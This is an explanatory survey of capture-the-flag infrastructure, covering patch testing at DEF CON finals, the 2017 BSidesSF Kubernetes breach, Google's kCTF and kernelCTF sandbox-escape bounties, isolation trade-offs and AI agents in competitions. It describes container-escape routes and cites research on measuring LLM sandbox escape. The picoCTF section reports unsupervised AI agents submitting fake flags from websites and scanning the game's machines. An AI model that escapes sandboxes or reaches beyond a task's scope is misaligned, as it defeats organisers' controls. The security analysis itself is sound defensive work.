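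PPP would not necessarily have won without the fault. Both teams had reported it, and both seem to have lost flags to it. Invalid flags also affect defence points, which depend on recorded thefts from other teams. The organisers warn that if one thing had gone differently, it would have gone differently for everyone. They mention a team that complained bitterly in 2018 about a service that had used too much processor time. The team believed it had been hurt most, but it hadn't been the first to work out an attack on the service and was almost certainly not the worst affected. The event record can't show whether PPP would have won in 2020, because nobody knows which attacks would have succeeded or how teams would have spent the hours they lost.

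### Testing patches once, or checking services all the time

The penalty that caused the confusion was left over from the traditional attack-defense game, in which teams lost points when regular checks found their services broken. Members of Order of the Overflow had found this frustrating as players, because a team could lose points for failing a test it couldn't see and didn't understand.

From 2018, the organizers tested each patch when a team uploaded it. If the patched service no longer did its job, they didn't install it, and the team's old version kept running. The 2018 rules also said that the organizers would remove an installed patch if it later failed the tests. Teams earned no points for availability. In 2021, 274 of the 510 patches that teams tried to install went live.

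Testing on upload only works if the organisers control the machines. A team that runs its own can change the service after passing a test, so somebody has to keep checking. Testing on upload also keeps teams from losing availability points when the organisers' computers are overloaded, as they were in 2018.

But a single test is easier to prepare for than a day of checks, so a team could write a patch that passed the test and then shut the service down to protect its flags. Order of the Overflow (2021) therefore told teams that the organisers would examine patches by hand after installing them and would disqualify, even after the game, any team that had tricked the tests. For most services in 2018, the organisers also limited which files and how many bytes a patch could change, partly to rule out "superman defenses".

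Examining patches by hand also led to an error in 2020. One service had a rule against obfuscated patches, meaning code deliberately made hard to read. After another team complained, the organisers looked quickly at a patch from Tea Deliverers, agreed that it was obfuscated and cut the team off from the game for about six minutes, roughly one tick. It turned out that the team had only compressed the file with a common tool, a step that is easy to undo. The organisers had by then told the team that they didn't count this as obfuscation.

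The service bdooos didn't work with tests on upload, so at the last minute the organisers went back to regular checks for that service alone. Neither method was clearly to blame for the stale flags that followed, but using both in one game gave the organisers a plausible wrong explanation for them, and probably caused more trouble than either method would have on its own.

### A proposal to let the organisers run the attacks

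Order of the Overflow ran the patched services on its own machines, but the teams still launched their attacks from their own. This was also normal at the 2025 finals, which a different group, the Nautilus Institute, organized. SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025), a finalist's account, mentions a script that ran the team's attacks against every rival each tick and submitted the flags.

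Overseers Collective proposed to take over the finals and change this in its *DEF CON Capture the Flag Organizers Proposal* (2025), written after that summer's conference, DEF CON 33. Teams would upload each attack as a container, and the organisers would run all the attacks with equal processing power, memory and network access.

The Overseers argue that the existing arrangement favours teams with experience of DEF CON. Many teams attacking at once can overload the organisers' machines, and a team whose attack fails can't tell whether the rival has fixed the flaw or the network is congested. Limits on connections also vary, and newcomers may not know about them. In 2025 the organisers changed how attack programs find the services, and teams had to rewrite their tools at the start of the first day.

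Under the bid, the organisers would have to run and confine the teams' attack programs, as well as the vulnerable services and players' patches they ran in the 2018–2021 design. An uploaded attack could not reach the internet, but it could do anything else its team could do, including reading recorded traffic and submitting new patches, so it would need access to some of the organisers' systems. However, the organisers could cap each attack's resources directly, which is harder when the attack runs on a player's own computer.

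The Overseers also wanted to bring back regular checks. A team whose service failed a check would earn no defence points for that one-minute round. They promised to publish all their software at least a month before the finals, so that teams could test their attacks in the same environment. Order of the Overflow had published its software only after its last finals.

Organisers had run players' attacks before, including at iCTF in 2012 and 2013. The 2016 DEF CON finals also included a machine player from the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between automated hacking systems. At those finals, the organisers told some teams that the system would rerun submitted attacks in later rounds. It didn't, and the organisers had to rescore the game afterwards, according to Legitimate Business Syndicate's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016). Teams that launch their own attacks can at least see when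 one has stopped running and restart it.

DEF CON chose the Benevolent Bureau of Birds, not the Overseers, as the new organisers. It introduced them in a post of 3 March 2026, reproduced in its *Call for Hosts* (2026). The Birds are students and alumni of the University of British Columbia and Carnegie Mellon University, according to UBC Computer Science's *UBC competitive hacking team to organize this year's top-tier cybersecurity competition* (2026).

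## BSidesSF 2017 and Google's kCTF: many challenges on one shared cluster

Unlike the DEF CON finals, a jeopardy game open to anyone on the internet may have hundreds of teams and only a handful of organisers. To save work, the organisers often run all the live puzzles, which players usually call challenges, as containers on one shared cluster.

BSidesSF ran many challenges on one shared cluster in February 2017, and a player gained control of the cluster. Eastes later listed three ways to get from one challenge to the others: through the kernel that the containers share, through the cluster's control interface, and through the store that holds the containers' files.

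The organisers had considered the risk of an attack through the kernel. They ran every puzzle under an account without administrator rights, and put the puzzles that needed their own network on other clusters. They also meant to limit which kernel functions a puzzle could use, but ran out of time. Eastes thought it unlikely that anyone would use a kernel flaw to attack a little-known game for beginners and intermediate players. The two faults that exposed the flags didn't involve the kernel.

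### A management credential in every container

In 2017 Kubernetes put a file containing a credential for its control interface inside every container it started, whether or not the program there needed it. The BSidesSF organisers knew that the machines running the containers needed access to the control interface, but they assumed that the containers had no access unless somebody switched it on.

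The puzzle that proved them wrong was a website called Zumbo. In its second stage, players had to use a flaw in the site to read a private file containing the flag, but the flaw also let them read other files. The player noticed from one of these that the site was running on Kubernetes. He then used the flaw to read the credential, which let him run programs in any container and start new ones.

At the time, Kubernetes had no setting to turn this feature off, because its developers had kept the feature for older software. The organisers instead placed an empty, read-only folder over the location where the credential would appear. By July 2018, Kubernetes had added the setting.

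Both repairs hide the credential but leave its permissions unchanged. Eastes expected the long-term solution to be role-based access control, which limits what each credential can do. A player who stole a credential with no permissions would gain nothing from it.

Eastes admits that reading the documentation more carefully would have prevented the problem, but he also calls the default insecure. The default seems the more serious fault, because a small team chooses a ready-made cluster largely to avoid learning how every part works.

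### Flags inside the images

A container starts from an image, a stored copy of all the files it needs. BSidesSF kept its images in a private store on Google's cloud, and the machines in the cluster needed credentials to download them. Google's cloud provides these to programs running on a machine through a metadata service, which is an internal web server. The service also gave the credentials to programs inside the containers.

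A player who could run code in one puzzle could therefore have obtained the machine's credential and downloaded the images of other puzzles. Some of those images contained source code and flags. The player would also have needed the project and image names, which Eastes thought would be easy to guess. The player who reported the first fault did not find this one, and Eastes mentions nobody else who did.

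Eastes suggests two fixes. The first is to leave flags and source code out of the images and add them when each container starts. The images could then be more or less public, although separating the files would have been difficult for some of the BSidesSF puzzles. The second, which Eastes preferred but had not tried, is to stop containers from reaching the metadata service. This protects everything the credential gives access to, not only the files that organisers remember to move.

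Eastes concluded that Kubernetes was probably a bad choice for a CTF, and that his team would probably not use the same setup again.

### The same event three years later

BSidesSF was still using Kubernetes in 2020. That year's game had 48 puzzles and lasted 31 hours, and 175 teams found at least one flag. All the puzzles ran in one cluster, usually with three copies of each, but the organisers had changed what a player could reach from inside a container.

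They had turned off the automatic credentials. A new version of the metadata service gave each puzzle an identity that had no rights unless someone granted them. The machines' own account could do little more than write logs and download images. Network rules kept the puzzles from contacting one another. The limits on kernel functions that the 2017 team had wanted were now in place. The scoreboard ran on a separate Google service with its own database.

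As far as the organisers could tell, no players got through. The organisers caused the worst failure themselves, when one of them tried to speed up a slow scoreboard database query during the game. The new query produced about 7.5 million rows each time it ran. As pages slowed, Google's service started more copies of the scoreboard, eventually about 175, and most of them sent the same query to the same database. The scoreboard went down for about an hour.

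### kCTF: a fresh sandbox for every connection

Hardening a cluster like this takes knowledge that many organisers don't have. Google offers a free, ready-made design called kCTF. Google's *kCTF in 8 minutes* describes how it puts each puzzle inside several layers:

1. When a player connects, a program called nsjail starts a new copy of the puzzle in its own sandbox.
2. Nsjail itself runs inside a container.
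3. That container runs on one of the virtual machines that make up the cluster, next to a second container that tests the puzzle.

If ten players connect to the same puzzle, each gets their own sandbox, though all ten sandboxes may be in one container. A player who takes over the vulnerable program can crash it or fill its memory without disturbing the other nine, and gets a clean copy after reconnecting.

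The puzzle's author must list every file that the sandbox may contain. This requirement would probably have prevented the takeover at BSidesSF. Kubernetes could still have put its credential in the container, but a website running inside the sandbox could not have read it unless the author had listed it.

All the sandboxes and containers on one virtual machine share its kernel, so Google goes too far when it claims that the sandbox makes it impossible for a player who can run code to affect other participants.

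The second container holds the health check, which can run the author's solution against the puzzle. If the solution fails, Kubernetes stops sending players to that copy and restarts it. The check can also detect a puzzle that still accepts connections but has become impossible to solve, perhaps because of a change elsewhere in the cluster.

To discourage floods of connections, organisers can require a proof of work, a calculation that the player's computer must finish before it can connect. If the calculation takes two seconds, ten connections require 20 seconds of computing, while 1,000 require more than half an hour. Proof of work is off by default in kCTF, but organisers can turn it on during the game. They can also tighten the sandbox's resource limits, for example if someone is using the puzzles to mine cryptocurrency.

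### What kCTF protects, boundary by boundary

Google's *Security Threat Model* covers the places where an attacker might cross from one part of kCTF to another, starting with the player's connection to the game. An attacker could intercept that connection, or could already have taken over the player's computer, which Google treats as outside kCTF's responsibility.

Giving each connection a fresh sandbox keeps players apart, but some challenges must keep a player's data after the connection ends. For example, a website might have a flaw in how it opens uploaded pictures. A player uploads a specially made picture and then returns to view it, but if the second visit gets a new, empty sandbox, the picture is gone. The organisers therefore need storage that lasts between connections, and other players' sandboxes use the same storage.

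Another player might now find the picture and use it to get the flag without discovering the flaw, and Google warns about such leftovers. The shared storage also connects every sandbox to something outside it, so the author has to design that connection carefully. This makes kCTF's standard protection weakest for puzzles that have to remember what players did.

The threat model treats availability separately. Kubernetes can add capacity when a game gets busy, and proof of work slows down a deliberate flood. Neither helps much if the organisers set the wrong limits or aren't monitoring the game.

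The next boundary separates the puzzles from Kubernetes. Google acknowledges that a player inside a puzzle could take over the system by exploiting a flaw in the Linux kernel or Kubernetes.

The puzzle authors' accounts are a risk too. Authors log in to the cluster through Google's cloud, and an intruder who got into one account could undermine the whole competition. Even a perfect sandbox wouldn't prevent this, because the intruder wouldn't need to enter it.

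kCTF stores the flags and the authors' solutions in the puzzles' container images, which are kept in a private store on Google's cloud. BSidesSF did the same with some of its flags in 2017. This is safe while the store stays private, but anyone who gains access to it gets the answers along with the puzzles.

Google also considers how much effort an attack would take and what the attacker would gain, which is usually just reputation. Inviting researchers to look for flaws makes it less likely that one remains for an attacker to use. Better monitoring would force attackers to prepare more carefully, though Google was still working on monitoring when it wrote the document. Google also says players are less likely to attack a game that is fair and well made. This reasoning resembles Eastes's about kernel flaws in 2017, and it holds only while such flaws take a lot of effort to find or use.

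### Paying people to break the infrastructure

In 2020 Google began paying people who could break out of kCTF, which made the infrastructure, normally out of scope, the target. Google's *kCTF VRP Setup* describes two flags on a demonstration cluster. A participant gets a command line inside a sandbox without having to solve a puzzle first.

The first flag is outside that sandbox but in the same container, so capturing it shows that the participant has escaped from nsjail. The second is in a separate container that runs an idle program and accepts no connections. To reach it, the participant also has to get past the isolation between containers. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, likewise put the flag outside the container that an AI model has to escape, in the surrounding virtual machine.

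Each of Google's flags contains the name of its challenge, a time, and a code that only someone with the right key can produce. Google replaces the flags frequently, so a captured flag shows which boundary the player crossed and roughly when. Kubernetes supplies the flags separately from the container images, as Eastes had recommended for BSidesSF.

Google did not want to hold details of unfixed flaws, so someone who found one first sent only a checksum, a short string computed from the exploit file. The checksum revealed nothing useful about the exploit. After a fix became public, the finder had a week to send the file. Google could then check that the file matched the checksum, which showed that the finder already had the exploit when they sent the checksum.

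Google raised the maximum reward to $50,000 in 2021, to $91,000 in February 2022 and to $133,000 that August. It also added a kernel with experimental protections to the programme. Google expected these protections to hinder 9 of the 10 vulnerabilities and 10 of the 13 exploits it had received in the preceding year, according to a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Google's New Bug Bounties Include Their Custom Linux Kernel's Experimental Security Mitigations*.

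In *Learnings from kCTF VRP's 42 Linux kernel exploits submissions* (2023), Google reported that the programme had paid $1.8 million in total. Sixty per cent of the past year's submissions used flaws in io_uring, a fairly new part of the kernel that lets programs read and write data more efficiently. Google had paid about $1 million for those flaws. Every submission that got past the experimental protections used io_uring.

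Google restricted io_uring in its own products and said it considered the feature safe only for trusted components. Few CTF puzzles are likely to need it, so an organiser could have turned it off with little disruption and blocked more than half of that year's submissions. The submitters might have exploited another part of the kernel instead, since rewards attract researchers to whichever part looks most promising.

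### KernelCTF, the successor

In June 2023 Google moved kernel exploits into a new programme called kernelCTF. The older kCTF programme continued to accept attacks on Kubernetes and the other software around the kernel, but returned to its original, lower rewards.

KernelCTF is a permanent contest with its own flags. *I Missed One TLB Shootdown* (Anand, 2026), a hobbyist's account of taking part, describes the setup. Google starts a particular version of Linux in a virtual machine and runs the participant's program there as an ordinary user inside an nsjail sandbox. The flag is outside the sandbox, and only the virtual machine's administrator can read it. The participant has to take over the kernel inside the virtual machine. The software that runs the virtual machine and Google's own computers are out of scope.

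The contest was still running in September 2026, when Anand described capturing one flag from Linux 6.12.96 with a flaw that was already public. Another participant had claimed the slot for that version before his submission, number 659, and Google pays the basic reward only for the first submission for each version. According to the rules from when Linux 6.1 was the main target, a new version came out every two to four weeks on average.

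Under those rules, a participant could combine several rewards:

| What the exploit achieves | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| First to capture the flag on the current long-term version of Linux | $21,337 |
| Works in at least 90% of runs | $10,000 |
| Doesn't need "user namespaces", a feature that gives ordinary users limited administrator powers in an environment of their own | $20,000 |
| Uses a flaw that was unknown and unfixed | $20,000 |
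| Also works on the kernel that Google uses for its container machines, without user namespaces or io_uring | $21,000 |
| Total | $92,337 |

Recent rewards match this total exactly. *Linux Kernel Bug Could Elevate Privileges* (gHale, 2026) reports that researchers at Seoul National University received $92,337 for a flaw they called Bad Epoll. According to SecurityWeek, the company Nebula Security received the same sum for using a flaw called GhostLock to escape from a container. The scale has therefore probably changed little, though Google could have reached the same total another way.

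Requiring a flag also spares Google from judging whether a report is plausible, because a made-up kernel exploit would not produce one. On 1 October 2026, Google's separate programme for its open-source software stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that automated submissions had risen sharply and that most were invalid.

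AI systems can also write working exploits. *ExploitGym* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, draws some of its tasks from past kernelCTF submissions. In November 2026, *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had found 948 separate Linux kernel flaws and built an exploit for each that gave an ordinary user full administrator rights. The average cost was about $1,280, roughly a seventieth of the $92,337 reward.

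Some of those exploits might not work from inside a hardened container, which may block the part of the kernel they depend on. KernelCTF pays an extra $20,000 for exploits that don't use user namespaces, which suggests that such restrictions make attacks harder. In 2017 Eastes could reasonably assume that nobody would bring a new kernel exploit to a beginners' game, but organisers will no longer be able to assume this if other models reach the same ability at a similar price.

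### A private copy for every team

kCTF starts a new sandbox for each connection. Another approach is to give each team its own copy of a challenge and keep it running for a while. The team can then upload a file, disconnect and find the file still there when it reconnects, without sharing storage with other teams.

*GitOps for Capture the Flag Platforms* (Albrechtsen, Mauro and Worm, 2026) describes a system of this kind, CTF Pilot, and its use in BrunnerCTF, a Danish-run game held in August 2025. When a team asks for a puzzle, the system fills in a template with the team's identifier and starts the puzzle's containers at their own address. Network rules separate them from other teams' containers. Each team can run only a limited number at once, and the system deletes them after a set time.

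The organisers keep the descriptions of all the puzzles and the cluster's settings in a shared repository that records every change. A program in the cluster compares what is running with what the repository describes and corrects any difference. The organisers could build the whole system in under 30 minutes and shut it down in under 10.

BrunnerCTF had 1,491 registered teams and 83 puzzles. Of the puzzles, 54 were only text or files to download and needed no live target. Another 6 ran on servers that all teams shared, and the remaining 23 gave each team its own copy. At the busiest point, about 600 copies were running, using a total of about 8 processors and 43 gigabytes of memory, or roughly 72 megabytes per copy.

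The organisers had rented a cluster with 164 processors, but the whole system, including the scoreboard, never used more than about 26. Even so, the bill came to only €265.18, or about 18 cents for each registered team. More than half of that paid for a second cluster, which the organisers had used for about six weeks of testing.

The private copies worked better than the shared servers. Players overloaded some of the shared puzzles, and when a puzzle didn't run over the web, the organisers often couldn't tell from their logs which team was responsible. A team that overloaded its own copy slowed down only itself. This mattered because many players ignored the rule against brute-force guessing, and some copies received more than a million requests.

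The game still had a partial outage during its first 22 minutes. The program that routed incoming web traffic was supposed to start more copies of itself as traffic increased, but it stayed at three copies because the organisers had left out a setting for a small helper program that forwarded its logs. All the teams depended on the routing program, so having private copies of the puzzles did not help them. The organisers first suspected the scoreboard software, then found the real cause and gave the routing program more processing power and memory.

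Albrechtsen and colleagues report one attempt to escape from a container, and it failed. That is encouraging, but the count includes only attempts the organisers noticed, and they say their monitoring lacked detailed alerts. Other organisers told them that container escape was their biggest worry.

An escape could have been serious because the puzzles and the scoreboard, though on different machines, shared a cluster that also stored the puzzles' source code, the database password and an administrator's credential for the scoreboard. Albrechtsen and colleagues suggest using two clusters in future, much as the DEF CON organisers had done from 2018, but note that the second would need more computing resources. The total bill was €265, so the extra work of running a second cluster would probably matter more than the rent.

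### Containers, virtual machines and separate computers

When Eastes asked other organisers in 2017 how they isolated their puzzles, they mostly mentioned separate computers, virtual machines or a simple "chroot jail", which restricts a program to one part of the file system. These methods differ in what a player who has taken over one puzzle must break next:

| Method | What separates the puzzles | Cost and effort |
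| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate computers | Only the network connects them | Most hardware, and each computer needs its own upkeep |
| A virtual machine for each puzzle | The software that runs the virtual machines | A complete operating system for each puzzle, slower to start |
| Containers on a shared machine | The shared kernel | Little memory, quick to start and replace |
| Containers with a sandbox for each connection, as in kCTF | The shared kernel, with tighter limits on what a player can reach | As for containers, but authors must list every file a puzzle needs |
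| Chroot jails | The shared kernel, which restricts only the files a program can see | Cheapest, but leaves the most to protect by other means |

Google's rewards give a rough idea of how much stronger a virtual machine is. Its kvmCTF programme offers $250,000 for a complete escape from a virtual machine, according to SecurityWeek, nearly three times the $92,337 that the two recent kernel exploits earned. The amounts are only weak evidence of how difficult each escape is, because they also reflect how much Google cares about each kind of flaw, and its cloud uses virtual machines to keep customers apart.

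Virtual machines cost more to run, although the available figures are hard to compare. Cloud hosting cost about $11 per team for the 2017 iCTF and 18 cents per team for BrunnerCTF. But every iCTF team had its own machine for the whole game, while BrunnerCTF started most of its live puzzles only when teams asked for them. The two games also used different hosting companies, eight years apart.

Organisers can combine the methods. The machines in a kCTF cluster are themselves virtual machines, so a player who escapes from a container through a kernel flaw at first reaches only the other containers on that machine. BrunnerCTF had eight machines for its puzzles, including one for extra capacity. If the 600 puzzle copies were spread evenly across them, one escape would have exposed about 75. Putting the riskiest puzzles on a separate machine would reduce that number without requiring a virtual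 machine for each puzzle.

The Public University of Navarre in Spain, by contrast, used containers even for the machines that host its puzzles. Jimeno Miguel and Izal Azcárate (2026), in *CTF as a Service*, explain that containers start faster and use fewer resources than full virtual machines. They put every puzzle on its own private network and route all outside connections through one entrance, so that a player who takes over one puzzle can't connect directly to the next. But the entrance is also a container, so a player who exploits a suitable kernel flaw could reach it too if it ran on the same physical computer as the puzzle.

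The Navarre system runs several copies of each puzzle and sends each internet address back to the copy it used first, so returning players find their earlier work. Players still don't each get a private copy. If 30 players connect to a puzzle with three copies, about ten will share each one and could find or damage one another's files.

Isolating each puzzle more strongly also doesn't protect a credential that is available inside it. Ordinary virtual machines on Google's and Amazon's clouds also get credentials from a metadata service, like the one that exposed the images at BSidesSF. If the organisers had given each puzzle its own virtual machine there with the same permissions, a player who could run code in one of them could still have downloaded the flags for others.

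## People and machines on one scoreboard: from the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge to the competitions of 2026

Isolation stops players from collecting flags they haven't earned. Even when it works, a correct flag shows only that someone on the team, or a program working for it, found the answer, not who did the work or how much help they had. Teachers and organisers still use CTF scores to grade students and choose teams for finals.

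### Puzzle scores and exam marks

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Using Capture the Flag Games in University Courses* (Vykopal, Švábenský and Chang, 2020) compared students' CTF scores with their other marks in a beginners' security course at a university in Singapore. Two of the course's homework assignments were jeopardy games, with 8 and 15 puzzles. Of the 120 students, 37 agreed to take part in the study, and only two of them said they had played a CTF before.

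The researchers used rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of marks put the students in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| | Midterm test | Final exam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CTF score | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| CTF score with optional bonus puzzles | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Midterm test | | 0.89 |

Scores on the two written tests agreed with each other far better than with scores on the games. Exams and puzzles may call for different abilities, but the games were also bad at telling the students apart. At least half of the students got full marks on the required puzzles, probably because they had more than three weeks for each assignment and lost no points for using hints. Finishing early did not raise a student's score. The bonus puzzles improved the agreement between the games and the tests, presumably because they still separated the stronger students.

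Students who submitted more wrong flags tended to get lower midterm marks. The correlation was −0.47, which made the number of wrong flags about as good a predictor as the best of these scores. Vykopal and colleagues therefore advise teachers to record how students work, including how long they spend, and not just which flags they submit.

Flags are also easy to pass on. Twice, a student tried to submit the flag for a puzzle that was still locked, which is hard to explain unless someone else had supplied it. In an earlier contest that gave each player a different flag for the same puzzle, 14% of teams still submitted at least one shared flag.

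Vykopal and colleagues also cite a study by Chothia and Novakovic, who found that students' ability to capture flags agreed closely with their marks for written answers about the same puzzles. A flag therefore seems to be decent evidence that an honest student can solve that puzzle, but weaker evidence of security knowledge in general.

### What organisers' choices do to a score

HFCTF, a yearly game at the Hackfest conference in Quebec City, shows how much team size can matter. Hackfest's *HFCTF 2026* announced a 24-hour contest for teams of six. According to the game's team lead, dax (2026), in *A Look Back on HFCTF 2026 and Where Are We Headed*, there were 139 puzzles. If nobody slept, a team of six would have about one person-hour per puzzle, while someone playing alone would have about ten minutes. A high score therefore depends heavily on how much a team can do at once, and a brilliant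 specialist might add little.

Longer contests put less weight on speed and more on persistence. The style of the puzzles matters too. Vykopal and colleagues mention a common complaint that some puzzles are deliberately ambiguous or need a lot of guessing. Experienced players probably guess better because they know puzzle authors' habits, but that knowledge isn't much use against a real system.

Codegate, a large South Korean competition, no longer chooses its finalists by the scoreboard alone. According to the rules on CTFtime, the top 25 teams in the March 2026 qualifier had 24 hours to submit written explanations of their solutions, which the organisers reviewed before naming the finalists. This review should catch teams that copied flags without understanding them, but is less likely to catch teams that used an AI system, which can also write the explanations.

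### Machines against machines, and then against people

DARPA, a research agency of the US military, ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for machines that played with no human help. At the qualifier in June 2015, the entrants had 24 hours to examine 131 programs and together found flaws in 99. The top seven teams each received $750,000 to prepare for the final, an eleven-hour game in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016.

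The machines received previously unseen compiled programs. Each machine had to find the flaws, write exploits for its rivals' copies and repair its own copy without slowing it down. It also had to allocate its computing power among these jobs.

The machines sent their exploits and repaired programs to a referee, a set of computers run by the organisers, which ran and scored them all. In an ordinary attack-defense game, teams attack one another directly. The vulnerable programs used a stripped-down system with few ways to communicate and only one source of randomness, so the organisers could run them safely in isolation and see exactly what they did. The Overseers' 2025 proposal for the DEF CON finals has the same basic idea but lets people write the attacks.

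None of this involved language models. The machine with the best attack score combined fuzzing with symbolic execution. Fuzzing feeds a program many varied inputs to see what breaks, and symbolic execution works out mathematically what input would make the program reach a given point.

Mayhem won the Cyber Grand Challenge, and ForAllSecure, the Pittsburgh company that built it, received $2 million. The organisers of the DEF CON finals had adapted that year's contest to the machines' format so that Mayhem could take part. It played against 14 human teams over the next few days and came last.

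Finishing last against some of the best teams in the world was respectable for a machine playing alone. But the format suited Mayhem, because the targets were small compiled programs on a simplified system. Mayhem had no way to attempt many of the puzzles in an ordinary jeopardy game, such as breaking a cipher or exploiting a website.

DARPA later held another contest, the AI Cyber Challenge. A team that included researchers from KAIST, a South Korean research university, won the final at DEF CON in August 2025 and received a $4 million prize.

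### Hack The Box: AI in the strongest teams

By 2025, AI agents could play ordinary jeopardy games. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Carnegie Mellon University, describes an April 2025 contest between eight AI teams and 403 human teams. Five of the AI teams solved 19 of the 20 puzzles, and the best of them finished just outside the top 20. Hack The Box, which ran the contest, sells cybersecurity training, so it has a commercial interest in showing that people still need to learn these skills.

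In November 2025 Hack The Box ran a larger comparison, NeuroGrid, in which AI-assisted teams and human-only teams faced the same 36 puzzles. The AI-assisted teams solved puzzles at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams (Pogorelec, 2026, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*). Among the top 5% of teams the ratio fell to 1.69, though the best AI-assisted teams worked three to four times faster. People did better only at the very top, where the best human team solved all 36 puzzles and the best AI team solved 32.

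These figures could mean that AI helps weaker teams the most, or they could reflect who entered each side. The human-only side may include many beginners who solve a puzzle or two and leave, while a team that sets up an AI agent is probably more committed. That difference would give the AI side a large lead across the whole field and a smaller one at the top, even if AI helped everybody equally.

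The result of 36 against 32 compares only two teams, and would have been different if the best human team had not competed. It is also a year old. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December 2026 that two newer OpenAI models had beaten the most difficult simulated network the UK's AI Security Institute had built.

Hack The Box's 2026 benchmark event let teams register AI agents as players with their own accounts. Fifty-four teams registered 93 agents, 46 of which were active. The agents made up 2.7% of the accounts and submitted 4.2% of the flags, so agent accounts submitted, on average, about one and a half times as many flags as accounts overall.

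Stronger teams were much more likely to have an agent. Of the top 25 teams, 17 had one, compared with 16 of the 75 teams ranked from 26th to 100th. This makes the agents' contribution hard to judge, because the people on those teams may also have produced far more than average. The count also leaves out some uses of AI. A player who asked a chatbot for help and then submitted the flag from a personal account would presumably count as a person.

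Teams had also become faster. In 2024 the median solve came 26 hours into the competition, and in 2026 it came after 13.8 hours. The number of teams that completed every puzzle rose from 2 to 15. But the puzzles, the entrants and their tools had all changed, and Hack The Box can't separate their effects.

*Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes the company's researchers, who say their findings "do not establish that AI caused teams to perform better." The researchers also say that AI is most valuable when people who already understand the problem direct it. They may well be right, but their data doesn't test this claim either. To test it, organisers would have to decide at random which teams could use AI, with both experts and beginners in each group.

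### Codegate: eighteenth among teams, second among juniors

An agent that plays alone avoids some of this confusion because no human teammates share the credit. The Codegate finals in Seoul on 23 and 24 July 2026 included an "AI Hacker" built by KAIST and the Codegate Security Forum. The Korea Times (2026) calls it an autonomous agent and a special guest, and it could not win a prize.

Codegate had two divisions. In the general division, 20 human teams played for 24 hours. In the junior division, 20 people under 19 played individually for 12 hours. All qualified through an online round with 3,333 participants, except the previous year's winning team, which qualified automatically. The AI finished 18th in the general division and second in the junior division (김, 2026, *'코드게이트 2026' 성료...일본팀 일반부 우승*, ZDNet Korea).

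The same entrant's two results show how much a rank depends on the opposition. A reporter could write that the AI had beaten 19 of the 20 best young hackers or that it had lost to 17 of 20 teams. The divisions differed in players' ages, length and whether people could work together. According to CTFtime, some of the puzzles may also have differed.

The AI's rank in the general division also changed during the game. It was 18th an hour after the start and seventh by 2 p.m., according to an earlier report, *KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경* (김, 2026). It had briefly ranked higher than seventh, and it finished 18th.

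The scoring system may explain part of the fall. At Codegate, a puzzle lost value as more teams solved it. Suppose, more simply than in the real rule, that each puzzle is worth 1,000 points divided by the number of teams that have solved it. A fast player who solves four puzzles, each also solved by one other team, has 2,000 points. If ten teams have solved each of those puzzles by the end, the same four are worth 400. A team that spent all night on one puzzle and was the only one to solve it would have 1,000.

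An organiser also told 김 that many teams had already solved puzzles but were still checking their answers before submitting them. If the AI submitted flags as soon as it had them, the afternoon ranking probably overstated how well it was doing against the other teams. Its results are consistent with solving the easier puzzles quickly and then getting stuck, but the rankings alone are not enough to confirm this.

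유 (2026) reports in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, published on the Korean site Newsway, that observers took the result as a sign AI could not yet match human strategy and judgement on complicated puzzles. But according to a subheading in the same report, combining several AI models decided who won. If so, the human teams were using AI too, and Codegate compared an agent working alone with skilled people who had agents of their own. Eighteenth place is then weak evidence of how the AI would do against people without AI, though it does suggest that in July 2026 good players still added something to what an agent could do alone.

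### Fifty teams with the same score

The largest body of evidence comes from picoCTF, Carnegie Mellon's contest for students. In 2026 it had 14,286 participants in 2,978 teams. Kearns and colleagues compared six years of results, looking especially at the teams ranked 6th to 50th.

| Year | Hard puzzles solved by teams ranked 6–50 | Points between 1st and 50th |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 |
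| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 |
| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 |

In 2026 the top 50 teams solved every puzzle, so only their finishing times separated them. One team finished the ten-day contest in under eight hours. Within five minutes of the start, somebody had solved half of the hard puzzles. In each of the previous two years that had taken around 40 minutes.

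Kearns and colleagues think AI is the most likely cause, although they could not see what tools the players used. They consider three other explanations, including easier puzzles and leaked flags. They say the puzzles' difficulty was stable and that similar flaws had once taken players days. Leaks usually produce a burst of late solutions from weaker teams, but in 2026 the strongest teams solved new puzzles quickly from the first minutes. Both arguments seem reasonable, though the first depends on the organisers' judgement of their own puzzles.

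Kearns and colleagues' third argument is weaker. They say a more talented intake should have raised everybody's results, but returning players improved less than before. Among players who returned before AI tools were widely available, 84% moved up in the rankings, compared with 41% of those who returned after 2023. But these figures measure rank, not ability, and a returning player can learn a lot and still fall in the rankings if the newcomers are much better. The drop therefore doesn't rule out a stronger intake, and it is poor evidence that AI has stopped people learning. Kearns and colleagues accept that rising competition explains part of the 43-percentage-point gap, but not all of it.

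Some players also seem to have let AI agents play unsupervised. A few told the organisers that their agents had found websites falsely claiming to list picoCTF flags and had submitted the made-up strings without checking them. These players wanted to contest their disqualification and have the websites taken down. The organisers' records also show automated scans of the game's machines for network services. An unsupervised agent may look for answers outside the puzzle, and its owner may not find out until the organisers complain.

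### HFCTF's two scoreboards

In October 2026, HFCTF tried separating players into two scoreboards, one for those using AI and one for those who promised not to, with the same puzzles on both. The following month, dax wrote that twice as many players had signed up for the No-AI contest as for the other. Fewer than 250 people attended in all, so the No-AI contest probably had at most about 165 players and the other about 80.

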